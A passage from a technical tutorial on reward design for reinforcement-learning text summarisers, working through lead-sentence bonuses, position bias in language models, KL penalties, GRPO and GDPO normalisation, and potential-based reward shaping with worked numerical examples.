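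Grenander later tried to treat the groups differently. An article counted as having a strong lead if its first three sentences scored at least 75% as high as the best extract, and only about a third of the test articles met that threshold. When trained only on strong-lead articles, BANDITSUM learned to copy the opening 99.99% of the time. Sending each article to the right method would have raised ROUGE-1 from 42.7 to 43.7, but that required knowing which articles had strong leads. The classifier built to predict this was right 62.5% of the time, less often than always predicting "weak" would have been, and the combined system scored only 41.8.

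A bonus given only when the lead is strong would be redundant. The designer could use the reference summaries to identify those articles during training, but ROUGE already scores the opening higher against the reference in exactly those cases.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The same problem affects an ordinary lead bonus. Suppose that across a news collection, replacing a later sentence with the opening raises ROUGE by 0.03 on average. A program trained on ROUGE will already learn to favour openings from that difference. If the designer sees the same pattern and adds a bonus of 0.03, the opening's average advantage becomes 0.06. In an article where a later sentence scores 0.02 higher on ROUGE than the opening, the bonus gives the opening the higher total reward.

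BANDITSUM's 70% alone does not prove a mistake. A program that can't tell which later sentence matters may do best by choosing the opening nearly every time, even if the opening is the best choice in only a minority of articles. The remedy for that is to improve how well the program interprets the text. When Grenander replaced BANDITSUM's sentence encoder with BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, the share of lead sentences fell from 70% to 58% and ROUGE-1 rose by one point. Adding the auxiliary loss to this version brought no further gain.

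A bonus for lead sentences double counts only if the main reward already reflects their importance. ROUGE against human summaries of the same genre does, and a reward model trained on people's preferences between such summaries probably does too. Ryang and Abekawa's 2012 summariser used no human summaries in its score, and word similarity doesn't measure how reporters order their facts, so its 1/position bonus added information that the rest of the reward lacked.

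### Position bias in current language models

Most of this evidence comes from extractive systems built before 2021. Current summarisers usually start from a large language model, which may already favour parts of the input besides the opening. Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024), in *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, proposed the broader term "position bias" for a model's tendency to unfairly favour any part of its input.

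Position bias is clearest in long documents. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) had eight open-weight models, with up to 14 billion parameters, summarise 1,049 Canadian legal opinions averaging about 4,400 words. It traced each summary back to its source sentences by greedy ROUGE-1 matching. The models drew heavily on the beginning and end of the opinions and neglected the middle, while the human summaries had no fixed pattern. The later the important arguments came on average, the less of them the models' summaries covered, with correlations between −0.09 and −0.37, not all of them statistically significant. For 40 scientific articles, the relationship was weak and mostly not significant, and the human summaries followed the models' pattern more closely.

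*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) describes the same U in summaries of debates. Five models under-represented speakers from the middle when they summarised a whole debate at once. Summarising in stages and then combining the partial summaries flattened the U for every model, without any change to a reward.

The effect is smaller in shorter texts. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compares summaries of product reviews and media interviews with each part of their sources. Average similarity was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end.

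Two studies of summaries that combine several news articles seem to disagree about whether the order of the articles matters. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three articles about abortion, each set in all six possible orders. The summaries were closer in meaning to an article when it came first, by 0.02 to 0.04 on BERTScore, a similarity measure based on a language model's representation of words. Order had no significant effect on word overlap or factual consistency. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) tested 13 open models on 181 news events, with the articles either in random order or arranged so that a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning one came first. None of their 195 statistical tests found a significant effect of order, and the average effect size was a negligible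 0.06 standard deviations.

Both results can be right, because the studies measured different things. Ma measured how close the summary was to each article in every position. Huang and colleagues measured the summary as a whole, including its share of neutral sentences and its balance of political views. A summary can draw slightly more on the first article without changing any of those measures. The studies also used different models, and neither tested whether a model favours the opening sentences within an article, which is what a lead bonus rewards.

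Larger models may have less position bias to begin with. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and varied that document's position. In English, accuracy varied with position by 6.8 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. Models that reason at length before answering showed almost no position bias. These results may not carry over to summarisation, where there is no question to indicate which information matters.

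### Reward position, supply it as an input, or leave it out

For a summariser trained on ROUGE or human preferences, the sensible default is to leave position out of the reward. A short training run without a bonus is enough to check this choice. Applying the same matching to the summariser's output and to the reference summaries shows how much of each comes from the opening. If the summariser already takes more from there than the references do, as BANDITSUM did, a bonus will widen the gap.

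Supplying position as an input, as Chali and colleagues did, lets the summariser learn how much it matters. If it also receives the genre as an input, it can learn to favour openings in news reports and ignore them in meeting minutes, which a fixed bonus can't do. However, many networks already receive the order of the text, so an explicit position feature may add little. It also doesn't protect a summariser trained on a single genre. In *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning* (2021), a summariser that received only position information lost a modest amount of performance on CNN/Daily Mail, where it was trained, and far more on XSum.

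A reward for position makes most sense when the main reward uses no human summaries or judgements and the plot for that genre has a clear peak at the start. It can also make sense when a summariser takes less from the opening than the references do, although a designer should first check whether the summariser is failing to process the opening properly. Sometimes the opening is part of the intended objective, as when a news agency requires every summary to include the first sentence of its report. A rule that always inserts that sentence is then simpler than a bonus, and ROUGE can't outweigh it.

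## Calculate what a bonus of a given size does to the policy

Suppose a designer is considering a bonus of 0.05 for each lead sentence. Its effect depends on how close the competing summaries are on the main reward and on what the training algorithm does with the rewards. The designer can calculate much of this before training.

Take three possible summaries of the same article, with a bonus $b$ for each lead sentence.

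| Summary | Lead sentences | Main reward | Total at b = 0.01 | Total at b = 0.02 | Total at b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| B | 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| C | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

B is the best summary by the main reward. A overtakes it when $0.40+3b$ is greater than $0.44+b$, which happens once $b$ exceeds 0.02. For any two summaries, with $n$ counting the lead sentences in each, the switching threshold is

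$$b^*=\frac{M(B)-M(A)}{n(A)-n(B)}$$

or the gap in quality divided by the difference in bonus count. A bonus of 0.05 is well past the threshold here, so a program that finds the highest total picks A and gives up 0.04 of main reward.

A worse summary can get a higher total reward only if its extra bonus makes up for its lower score. Each summary has at most three lead sentences, so the loss on any article is at most $3b$, or 0.15 for a bonus of 0.05. Keeping the loss to at most 0.01 on every article requires a bonus of about 0.003 or less.

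The threshold also varies between articles. If A had scored 0.43 instead of 0.40, a bonus of just over 0.005 would be enough to put it ahead of B. A bonus that looks safe for the average article can therefore change which summary scores highest for many others.

### Adding a KL penalty

A trained policy usually spreads its probability over many summaries instead of always producing the top scorer. With a KL penalty, the designer can calculate what that spread would be at the end of ideal training. For one document, the policy assigns a probability $\pi(y)$ to every summary $y$ so as to maximise

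$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and the probabilities must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard derivation. It adds the constraint with a multiplier $\lambda$, differentiates with respect to $\pi(y)$, and sets the result to zero:

$$R(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

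Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each summary's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$. Physicists know the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out.

$Z$ is awkward to calculate because it covers every possible summary, but it cancels when one probability is divided by another. For A and B,

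$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\times e^{(0.40-0.44)/\beta}\times e^{2b/\beta}$$

The last factor is the whole effect of the bonus, and it contains a 2 because A has two more lead sentences than B. When $b$ and $\beta$ are both 0.05, this factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, the bonus raises the odds of A over B from 0.45 to 3.3.

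If A, B and C were the only possible summaries and started out equally likely, their final probabilities would be 20%, 44% and 36% without the bonus and 72%, 22% and 7% with it. The bonus raises the average number of lead sentences from 1.0 to 2.4 and lowers the average main reward from 0.428 to 0.411. The average total, counting the bonus for both policies, still rises from 0.48 to 0.53.

The same calculation works for a real summariser with billions of possible outputs. Suppose that, after training without a bonus, the summariser would include an article's opening sentence in half of its summaries of that article. A bonus $b$ for including the sentence multiplies the odds of including it by $e^{b/\beta}$. The share rises to 73% if $b = \beta$ and to 95% if $b = 3\beta$. The ratio $b/\beta$ is therefore more informative than $b$ alone.

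### Why the same bonus can be mild or decisive

The table shows the odds of A over B for different values of $\beta$, assuming equal starting odds.

| β | No bonus | b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.018 | 403 |
| 0.001 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 × 10²⁶ |

The odds reach 1 at $b = 0.02$ for every value of $\beta$, but they change more sharply around that point when $\beta$ is smaller. At $\beta = 0.5$ a reader would hardly notice the bonus, while at $\beta = 0.001$ it works like a switch, and B practically disappears once $b$ passes 0.02.

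*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used setting and calculates that a reward difference of 0.1 then makes one output more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another. Two extra lead sentences, at a bonus of 0.05 each, add up to that difference. This ratio describes the end point of ideal training, and longer runs get closer to it than short ones.

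Starting odds are rarely equal, and they move the threshold. From the same formula, GX-Chen and colleagues derived the condition for two outputs to end up equally likely, which for A and B is

$$2b-0.04=\beta\log\frac{\pi_0(B)}{\pi_0(A)}$$

If B starts out ten times as likely as A, the bonus needed to make them equal rises from 0.02 to 0.078 when $\beta$ is 0.05, but only to 0.021 when $\beta$ is 0.001, because the starting model has almost no effect when the penalty is weak. If instead the starting model already tends to select openings and makes A ten times as likely as B, then with $\beta$ at 0.05, A ends up 4.5 times as likely as B with no bonus and 33 times as likely with a bonus of 0.05.

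GX-Chen and colleagues checked the condition on a toy problem in which the better of two good outputs was initially less likely. The formula predicted that the policy's preference would switch at a $\beta$ of 0.132, and in their simulation it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

The nominal $\beta$ can also be misleading when designers train in several rounds and reset the reference model to the current policy at the start of each. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ rounds have the same ideal end point as one round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. Five rounds at 0.05 would take the odds of A over B to 403 instead of 3.3. In that paper's experiments, the resets did better on the true objective than a lower $\beta$ did, even though the reward-model scores matched, so the two procedures are not equivalent in practice.

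### What group normalisation does to a small bonus

GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's spread, so the size of the bonus sometimes has no effect.

Suppose the program samples four summaries, all with a main reward of 0.43, and one of them earns a bonus $b$. The group mean is $0.43+b/4$, so the summary with the bonus is $3b/4$ above the mean and each of the others is $b/4$ below it. The standard deviation is

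$$\sqrt{\frac{(3b/4)^2+3(b/4)^2}{4}}=\frac{\sqrt3}{4}\,b\approx0.433\,b$$

and the advantage of the summary with the bonus is

$$\frac{0.75\,b}{0.433\,b}\approx1.73$$

The $b$ cancels, so a bonus of 0.0001 pushes the policy towards that summary as hard as a bonus of 0.01 does. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves the general result that multiplying all the rewards in a group by the same positive number leaves the normalised values unchanged.

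Some programs calculate the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the number of samples, which changes the advantage in the example from 1.73 to 1.5. Most programs also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a constant of 10⁻⁶ in its training code. With that constant, a bonus of 0.0001 in the example gives an advantage of 1.69 instead of 1.73. A constant of 10⁻⁴ would reduce it to 0.52, so the constant is worth checking before relying on a very small bonus.

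The push is stronger when fewer summaries in the group earn the bonus. If only one summary earns it in a group of $G$ with otherwise equal rewards, that summary's advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.6 for a group of eight and 7.9 for a group of 64. If every summary earns the bonus, it cancels out.

A bonus can do harm even when it only breaks ties on the main reward, because readers may not find the tied summaries equally good. The policy also uses the same network for every article, so if it learns from tied groups to prefer openings, that preference can carry over to articles whose important content comes later.

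### Near ties

Different summaries seldom have exactly the same ROUGE score. Exact ties are much more common when the main reward is a pass or fail on factual accuracy, or a judge's rating from 1 to 5. Near ties cause much the same trouble. Suppose four summaries have main rewards of 0.430, 0.431, 0.432 and 0.433. The worst has an advantage of −1.34. If it earns a bonus of 0.005, its advantage rises to +1.52, the highest in the group. If the main rewards were 0.40, 0.42, 0.44 and 0.46, the same bonus would leave the worst summary with a clearly negative advantage.

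Normalisation also affects summaries that earn no bonus. These are the advantages when the program samples A, B and C once each:

| Bonus per lead sentence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.37 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | −0.71 | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |
| 0.05 | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |

C scores only 0.01 below B on the main reward, and training without a bonus makes C more likely. Any bonus above 0.005 raises the group mean above C's score, so training makes C less likely. This threshold is a quarter of the bonus needed for A to overtake B, so checking only which summary scores highest would miss the change.

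Vojnovic and Yun (2025) showed in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that, in large groups, normalising rewards by their spread has the same effect as multiplying the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ by that spread. When only the bonus separates the summaries, the spread is proportional to $b$. Cutting the bonus to a tenth then also cuts the effective penalty to a tenth, so the balance between them stays the same.

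They also found that GRPO's original penalty leads to a different final policy from the one the exponential formula gives. With only two possible outputs and large groups, the output with the higher reward ends up with a probability of at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$, however small its lead. At a $\beta$ of 0.04, that is 99.8%. If A and B were the only options, raising the bonus from 0.019 to 0.021 would move nearly all the probability from B to A.

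The value 0.04 was the default in Hugging Face's training library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote. The current documentation, *GRPO Trainer*, gives a default of zero, which means no KL penalty. By default the library also sums the rewards before normalising the total, which includes dividing by the group's spread. A designer who adds a lead bonus and keeps these defaults gets the tie-breaking effect with no penalty to limit it.

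The library logs the share of samples whose group has zero spread. In a run without the bonus, this shows how often the main reward ties exactly. The designer has to measure this share before adding the bonus, because the bonus gives many of those groups a spread and so lowers the share. Some training code, including NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, can leave out groups with zero spread. A bonus would bring some of them back into training, where they would train the policy only on its use of lead sentences.

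### Leaving out the division

One remedy is to subtract the group mean but not divide by the spread. In the tied group, a bonus of 0.01 then gives an advantage of 0.0075 and a bonus of 0.0001 gives 0.000075, so the advantage is again proportional to the bonus.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) takes this approach for a language model with graded rewards. With the division, rewards of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 would produce the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, so the method instead multiplies every distance from the mean by a fixed 6. In a diagnostic run, training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak on both the training reward and a separate test of following instructions.

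*Part I* (2025), which compares training techniques for reasoning models, found that dividing by the spread of rewards made training unstable when nearly all the answers to a question earned similar rewards. When the spread stayed fairly high, dividing by it made little difference.

### GDPO: normalise each reward separately

In *GDPO* (January 2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues studied what training loses when a program adds several rewards together before normalising. In their simplest example, the program samples two answers and scores each on two pass-or-fail tests. If one answer fails both tests, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other passes one test or both.

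Summing the rewards also hides how much each one contributed. At a bonus of 0.02, A and B both total 0.46 and receive the same advantage, although A's main reward is 0.04 lower. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) proved in *BalCapRL* that, for graded rewards in general, an output's advantage within a given set of competing samples depends only on its total.

GDPO normalises each reward within the group first, then multiplies each result by a weight and adds them up. It then rescales the sums across the whole training batch to keep their overall size steady. In the two-test example, before this rescaling, an answer that passes one more test than the other now gets an advantage of 0.71, and one that passes two more gets 1.41.

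Separate normalisation doesn't preserve every difference. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one test and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. With equal weights, GDPO would give all three answers an advantage of zero, because the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites, although Liu and colleagues write that the advantages would be non-zero.

The experiments covered tool use, mathematics and programming. In tool use, the two rewards were for correct calls to outside software and for correct format. In mathematics, they were for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives percentages for three of the models. AIME is a set of competition mathematics problems.

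| Model and measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool-use accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME answers too long | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME answers too long | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

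Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO had fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten and less accurate in four. But all three models did worse on AIME after training with either method. The length reward was easy to earn, and the models reached nearly the full length score within about 100 steps while their accuracy dropped. GDPO later recovered more of the lost accuracy than GRPO did.

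Lowering the weight on length had surprisingly little effect. For the 7B model, a weight of 0.75 or 0.5 instead of 1 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it. Liu and colleagues attributed this to length being much easier to achieve than correctness. Under GRPO, another possible cause is that the weight on length cancels when all the answers to a question are right or all are wrong, as the tied-group calculation shows.

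Giving the length reward only for correct answers helped more. With that change, GDPO raised the 7B model's AIME accuracy to 57.7%, above its level before training, and 12.3% of its answers were too long.

Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the spread. On tool use, the model never learned the required format and scored 0%. Without the division, a reward's size matters again, which is a disadvantage when the sizes are badly matched. Here the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the larger reward may have outweighed the smaller one.

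None of these experiments involved summarising. The closest evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who trained models to describe images with separate rewards for accuracy, coverage and language quality, and reported better results from normalising each reward separately than from GRPO.

### A rare lead bonus under GDPO

Normalising each reward separately can make a small lead bonus far more powerful than its designer intended. Suppose only one summary in a group of eight includes the opening sentence and earns the bonus. After normalisation, the bonus gives that summary an advantage of about 2.6, whether $b$ is 0.05 or 0.0001. If both rewards have a weight of 1, the summary's combined advantage is about +1.1 even when its main reward is 1.5 standard deviations below the group mean.

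Once most summaries include the opening, the imbalance reverses. If seven of the eight include it, each of those gains about 0.4 from the bonus, and the one without it loses 2.6. A summary that skips an unimportant opening would need an exceptionally high main reward to offset that loss.

The designer therefore has to control the strength of the bonus through its weight. Suppose the standard deviation of the main reward within a group is 0.02. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.005 to the main reward before normalising, the one summary that earns it would gain about 0.2 in advantage. Under GDPO, a weight of about 0.08 on the bonus and 1 on the main reward has the same effect. The match holds only for that group, because the normalised bonus still grows as the feature becomes rarer.

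Unlike $b$, the weight doesn't cancel when the main reward ties. In a tied group of eight, a weight of 0.08 limits the bonus's contribution to the advantage to about 0.2, compared with 2.6 if the program adds the rewards first. If most groups in the batch tie, GDPO's last step weakens this limit by scaling the small advantages back up. Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) used a version without that step in *Decomposer* to train a model that turns music files into readable code. In that version, a small weight keeps the bonus small even if every group in the batch ties.

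## Choose a form for the bonus

The calculations so far treated a lead bonus as a fixed amount added to the finished summary's reward. A designer can also give the bonus in stages, subtract it at the end, fade it out during training, attach conditions to it, or replace it with a rule about which summaries the program may produce. These forms differ in whether they can give the highest total reward to a summary that doesn't have the highest main reward for its article.

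| Form | What the program receives | Can the best summary change? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | b for each lead sentence in the finished summary | Yes, once b passes the switching threshold |
| Payment at each step | A reward after every choice | Yes, and more easily if payments repeat |
| Potential-based shaping | b on choosing a lead sentence, all of it taken back on finishing | No |
| Faded bonus | An amount that shrinks to zero during training | Yes, until the bonus reaches zero |
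| Gate | Credit only if the summary meets a condition | Yes, within limits that the condition sets |
| Constraint | No payment, but some summaries are off limits | Yes, if the best one is off limits |

### Payment at each step

Suppose a summariser picks sentences one at a time and receives 0.05 immediately each time it picks a lead sentence. If later rewards count in full, two lead sentences still earn 0.10, and the switching threshold is the same as for a bonus at the end. Many learners, however, multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a gap of 0.04 in main reward that appears three steps later counts as 0.029, so an early bonus smaller than 0.04 can outweigh it.

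Repeated rewards cause more trouble. Rioux and colleagues tested two versions of REAPER's reward. The delayed version gave the program its summary's score only at the end, while the immediate version gave it the full score of the draft so far after every step. The immediate version lowered ROUGE-1 from 0.398 to 0.330 and ROUGE-L from 0.360 to 0.300. Ten runs with the delayed reward all had a ROUGE-1 between 0.393 and 0.403, so the drop in ROUGE-1 is far larger than the variation between runs.

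Rioux and colleagues blamed the settings $\gamma=1$ and $\lambda=1$, which they considered unsuitable for immediate rewards. The $\lambda$ setting controls how far back the learner passes credit for a reward, and at 1 every earlier choice gets full credit. The paper gives no calculation, but a simple one shows why $\gamma=1$ would matter.

Rewarding the program with its current score after every sentence favours summaries that take more steps. Suppose three sentences each add 1.0 to the score. The program receives 1, 2 and 3 as it adds them, then another 3 on finishing, for a total of 9. Six shorter sentences that add 0.4 each make a worse summary, with a final score of 2.4, but the program receives 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4 as it adds them, then another 2.4 on finishing, for a total of 10.8.

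The order in which the program picks sentences also matters. An article's first sentence adds a position bonus of 0.9 to every draft that contains it. In a four-sentence summary, that bonus totals 4.5 if the program picks the sentence first and 1.8 if it picks it last.

The immediate reward also weakens the penalty for exceeding the length limit. An overlong summary gets −1 in total with the delayed reward, but with the immediate reward the program keeps what it has already received. If it adds one sentence too many after the three above, it loses 1 for that sentence and 1 on finishing, which leaves 4. That is still more than the 2 it would earn for a summary of just one of those three sentences.

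Setting $\gamma$ to 0 would stop the bonus from accumulating, but the program would then always pick the sentence with the highest immediate score. This greedy selection had the lowest score and ROUGE in Ryang and Abekawa's comparison.

Henß, Mieskes and Gurevych (2015), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Adaptive Single- and Multi-Document Summarization*, avoided repeated payment by rewarding only the increase in ROUGE:

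$$r_t=\text{ROUGE}(s_{t+1})-\text{ROUGE}(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the draft before the choice and $s_{t+1}$ the draft after it. If successive drafts score 0.15, 0.24 and 0.30, the rewards are 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06. They add up to 0.30, the final score, so without discounting this reward has the same best summary as ROUGE itself.

But Henß and colleagues did discount, with $\gamma$ at 0.01. They chose the value by experiment and warned that a high one could lead to overfitting. A value as low as 0.01 makes the learner nearly greedy. Suppose one sentence adds 0.20 and leaves only 0.02 for the next to add, while another adds 0.15 and leaves 0.15. The second leads to the better summary, 0.30 against 0.22, but the learner prefers the first because its discounted total is 0.2002, against 0.1515 for the second.

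This did not obviously harm the results. Their ROUGE-1 on DUC2004 was 0.404, compared with REAPER's 0.403, although their program learned from human-written summaries and REAPER did not. A learner with such a low $\gamma$ mostly predicts how much ROUGE each sentence will add, which is close to ordinary regression. On single news articles from DUC2001, a regression baseline with fewer input features scored 0.457 on ROUGE-1, compared with 0.458 for the full system.

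### Potential-based shaping

The rewards of Henß and colleagues add up to the final score because each intermediate draft's score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, used the same cancellation to build an extra reward that leaves the best policy alone. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential and written $\Phi$. For a summariser that picks sentences in turn, a state is a draft. The extra reward for moving from draft $s$ to draft $s'$ is

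$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

They proved that adding $F$ to the reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged and that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, no other form of extra reward for moving between states does so in every task. A designer who uses another form has to rely on some specific property of the task.

The proof takes a few lines. For a summary that takes three steps, the discounted extra rewards are

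$$\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\bigr)+\gamma\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\bigr)+\gamma^2\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\bigr)$$

The terms with $\Phi(s_1)$ cancel, and so do those with $\Phi(s_2)$. In general, after $T$ steps, what remains is

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Here $s_0$ is the empty draft, so $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every summary of the article. In a task that never ends, the other term shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. A summariser does finish, so the designer has to give every finished summary a potential of zero. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this condition was added to the 1999 theorem later. The extra rewards then add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every summary, so they don't change which summary has the highest total. The constant also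 cancels in the exponential formula for training with a KL penalty.

To use this for lead sentences, let the potential of an unfinished draft be $b$ times the number of lead sentences in it. These are the extra rewards for a summary made of sentences 1, 2 and 17, with $b$ at 0.05 and no discounting:

| Step | Potential afterwards | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pick sentence 1 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Pick sentence 2 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
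| Pick sentence 17 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Finish | 0 | −0.10 |

Choosing a lead sentence adds $b$ to the reward immediately, and finishing subtracts every $b$ added. If the program kept the 0.10, this would be a fixed bonus given in steps, and it could change the best summary just as much. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) makes the general point that any potential left over at the end biases the total, because the leftover amount depends on where the program finished.

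Two coding mistakes can leave part of the bonus in place. The first is to omit the final deduction in summarisers that always pick three sentences and have no separate finishing step. The last pick has to include that deduction, so if a draft already has two lead sentences, the bonus for the third pick must be −0.10, even if it is a lead sentence too. The second is to leave $\gamma$ out of $F$ when the learner discounts. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the first of three picks receives a bonus of 0.05, the deduction at the finishing step is worth only 0.036 after discounting, so about 0.014 of the bonus remains.

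Even a paper written to demonstrate the theorem can leave out the condition on finished states. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) tests the theorem on a task with three states. Two forward moves reach the goal, the second earns a reward of 1, and staying put earns −0.1. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the best policy stayed the same under four sets of potentials, one with values up to 20 times the size of the reward. But the paper reports a total of 0.71 for a constant potential of 1, which is right only if the goal also has a potential of 1 instead of zero. With a constant of −10 at every state including the goal, each move would earn an extra 1. Staying put for ever would then be worth 9, and reaching the goal only 2.8. Setting the goal's potential to zero raises the value of reaching it to 10.9, which makes it the better choice again.

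### When shaping has nothing to guide

BANDITSUM goes from the document $d$ to a finished summary in one step, and the finished summary has a potential of zero. The extra reward is therefore $-\Phi(d)$ for every possible summary of that document, so subtracting the baseline removes it. The same happens in GRPO if the program adds up all the rewards for a summary before comparing it with the rest of its group. Shaping is harmless in these set-ups, but it can't guide learning.

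Shaping can fail to help even when the program chooses one sentence at a time. Some training methods credit each choice with the sum of the rewards that follow it. From a draft $s$, the remaining shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s)$ whichever sentence the program picks next, so they give a lead sentence no more credit than any other.

Shaping helps a learner that estimates the value of each draft and acts on those estimates while they are still rough. Early on, the estimates reflect the payment for a lead sentence but not yet the deduction. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 result showing that, for learners that keep a table of values, shaping affects choices in the same way as starting the table at $\Phi$ instead of zero. This holds if the learner's choices depend only on the differences between options. In that case, shaping follows Sutton and Barto's advice to put hints in the starting point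 rather than in the goal.

### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. According to Hounwanou and colleagues, a poor potential can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. They left the question of speed to later experiments. Bahrpeyma also cites experiments from 2025 in which adding a constant to the potential changed how well shaping worked with neural networks, although in theory it should make no difference.

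The size of $b$ still matters for learning. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, kept every potential below 0.9 in tasks where reaching the goal earned 1, so that the last step always had a positive reward. If a summary with a main reward of 0.40 has three lead sentences at 0.15 each, finishing it earns 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05, so a program that can keep adding sentences may learn to put off finishing.

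Changing the potential during training is safe only if the program keeps the bonuses and deductions consistent. Suppose the designer raises $b$ from 0.05 to 0.08 while a draft contains one lead sentence. The next step has to add the missing 0.03, even if the program picks a later sentence, because finishing will subtract 0.08. Programs that store past steps and train on them again can easily get this wrong. If the stored bonus stays at 0.05 and the program recalculates only the deduction, the lead sentence lowers the total reward by 0.03. Recalculating both, as Müller and Kudenko did, keeps the sum right for the current potential. But Bahrpeyma notes that the learner then trains on a series of different shaped tasks, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it will learn from them.

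A bonus that the program can earn only once cannot accumulate, but it can still change which course of action is best. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a study of milestone bonuses that language models wrote for agents in small grid worlds, such as a reward for picking up a key. A bonus at every step is worse, since it can favour long episodes and late finishes. In one task, bonuses written in a single attempt lowered the success rate from 64% to 38%, though results varied widely between runs. In another, bonuses revised after short test runs raised it from 2% to 98%. Extra rewards outside the theorem can therefore be very useful, but a designer has to test them.

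Language models write one token at a time, so they could use shaping for length as well as for position. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict after every token how much text remains, on a scale from −1 (a lot) to 0 (none). Used as a potential, this prediction would reward each token that brings the end closer. They set the prediction to zero at the end of the text and recommend freezing the predictor, because its predictions depend on the policy that produced the text. They have not yet used the predictor to train a policy.

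Zhang and colleagues also contrast shaping with an ordinary length penalty, which changes the program's objective. A designer who wants shorter summaries needs the penalty, because under shaping the best length is still whatever scores highest on the main reward. Likewise, shaping is suitable for lead sentences only if they are a hint about where to look. If readers want those sentences in the summary, a bonus that disappears when the summary is finished is unsuitable.

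### Fade the bonus to zero

A faded bonus can guide a program that receives only one total per summary. The simplest schedule shrinks it in a straight line over the first $K$ updates:

$$R_k(y)=M(y)+b\,\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{k}{K}\right)f(y)$$

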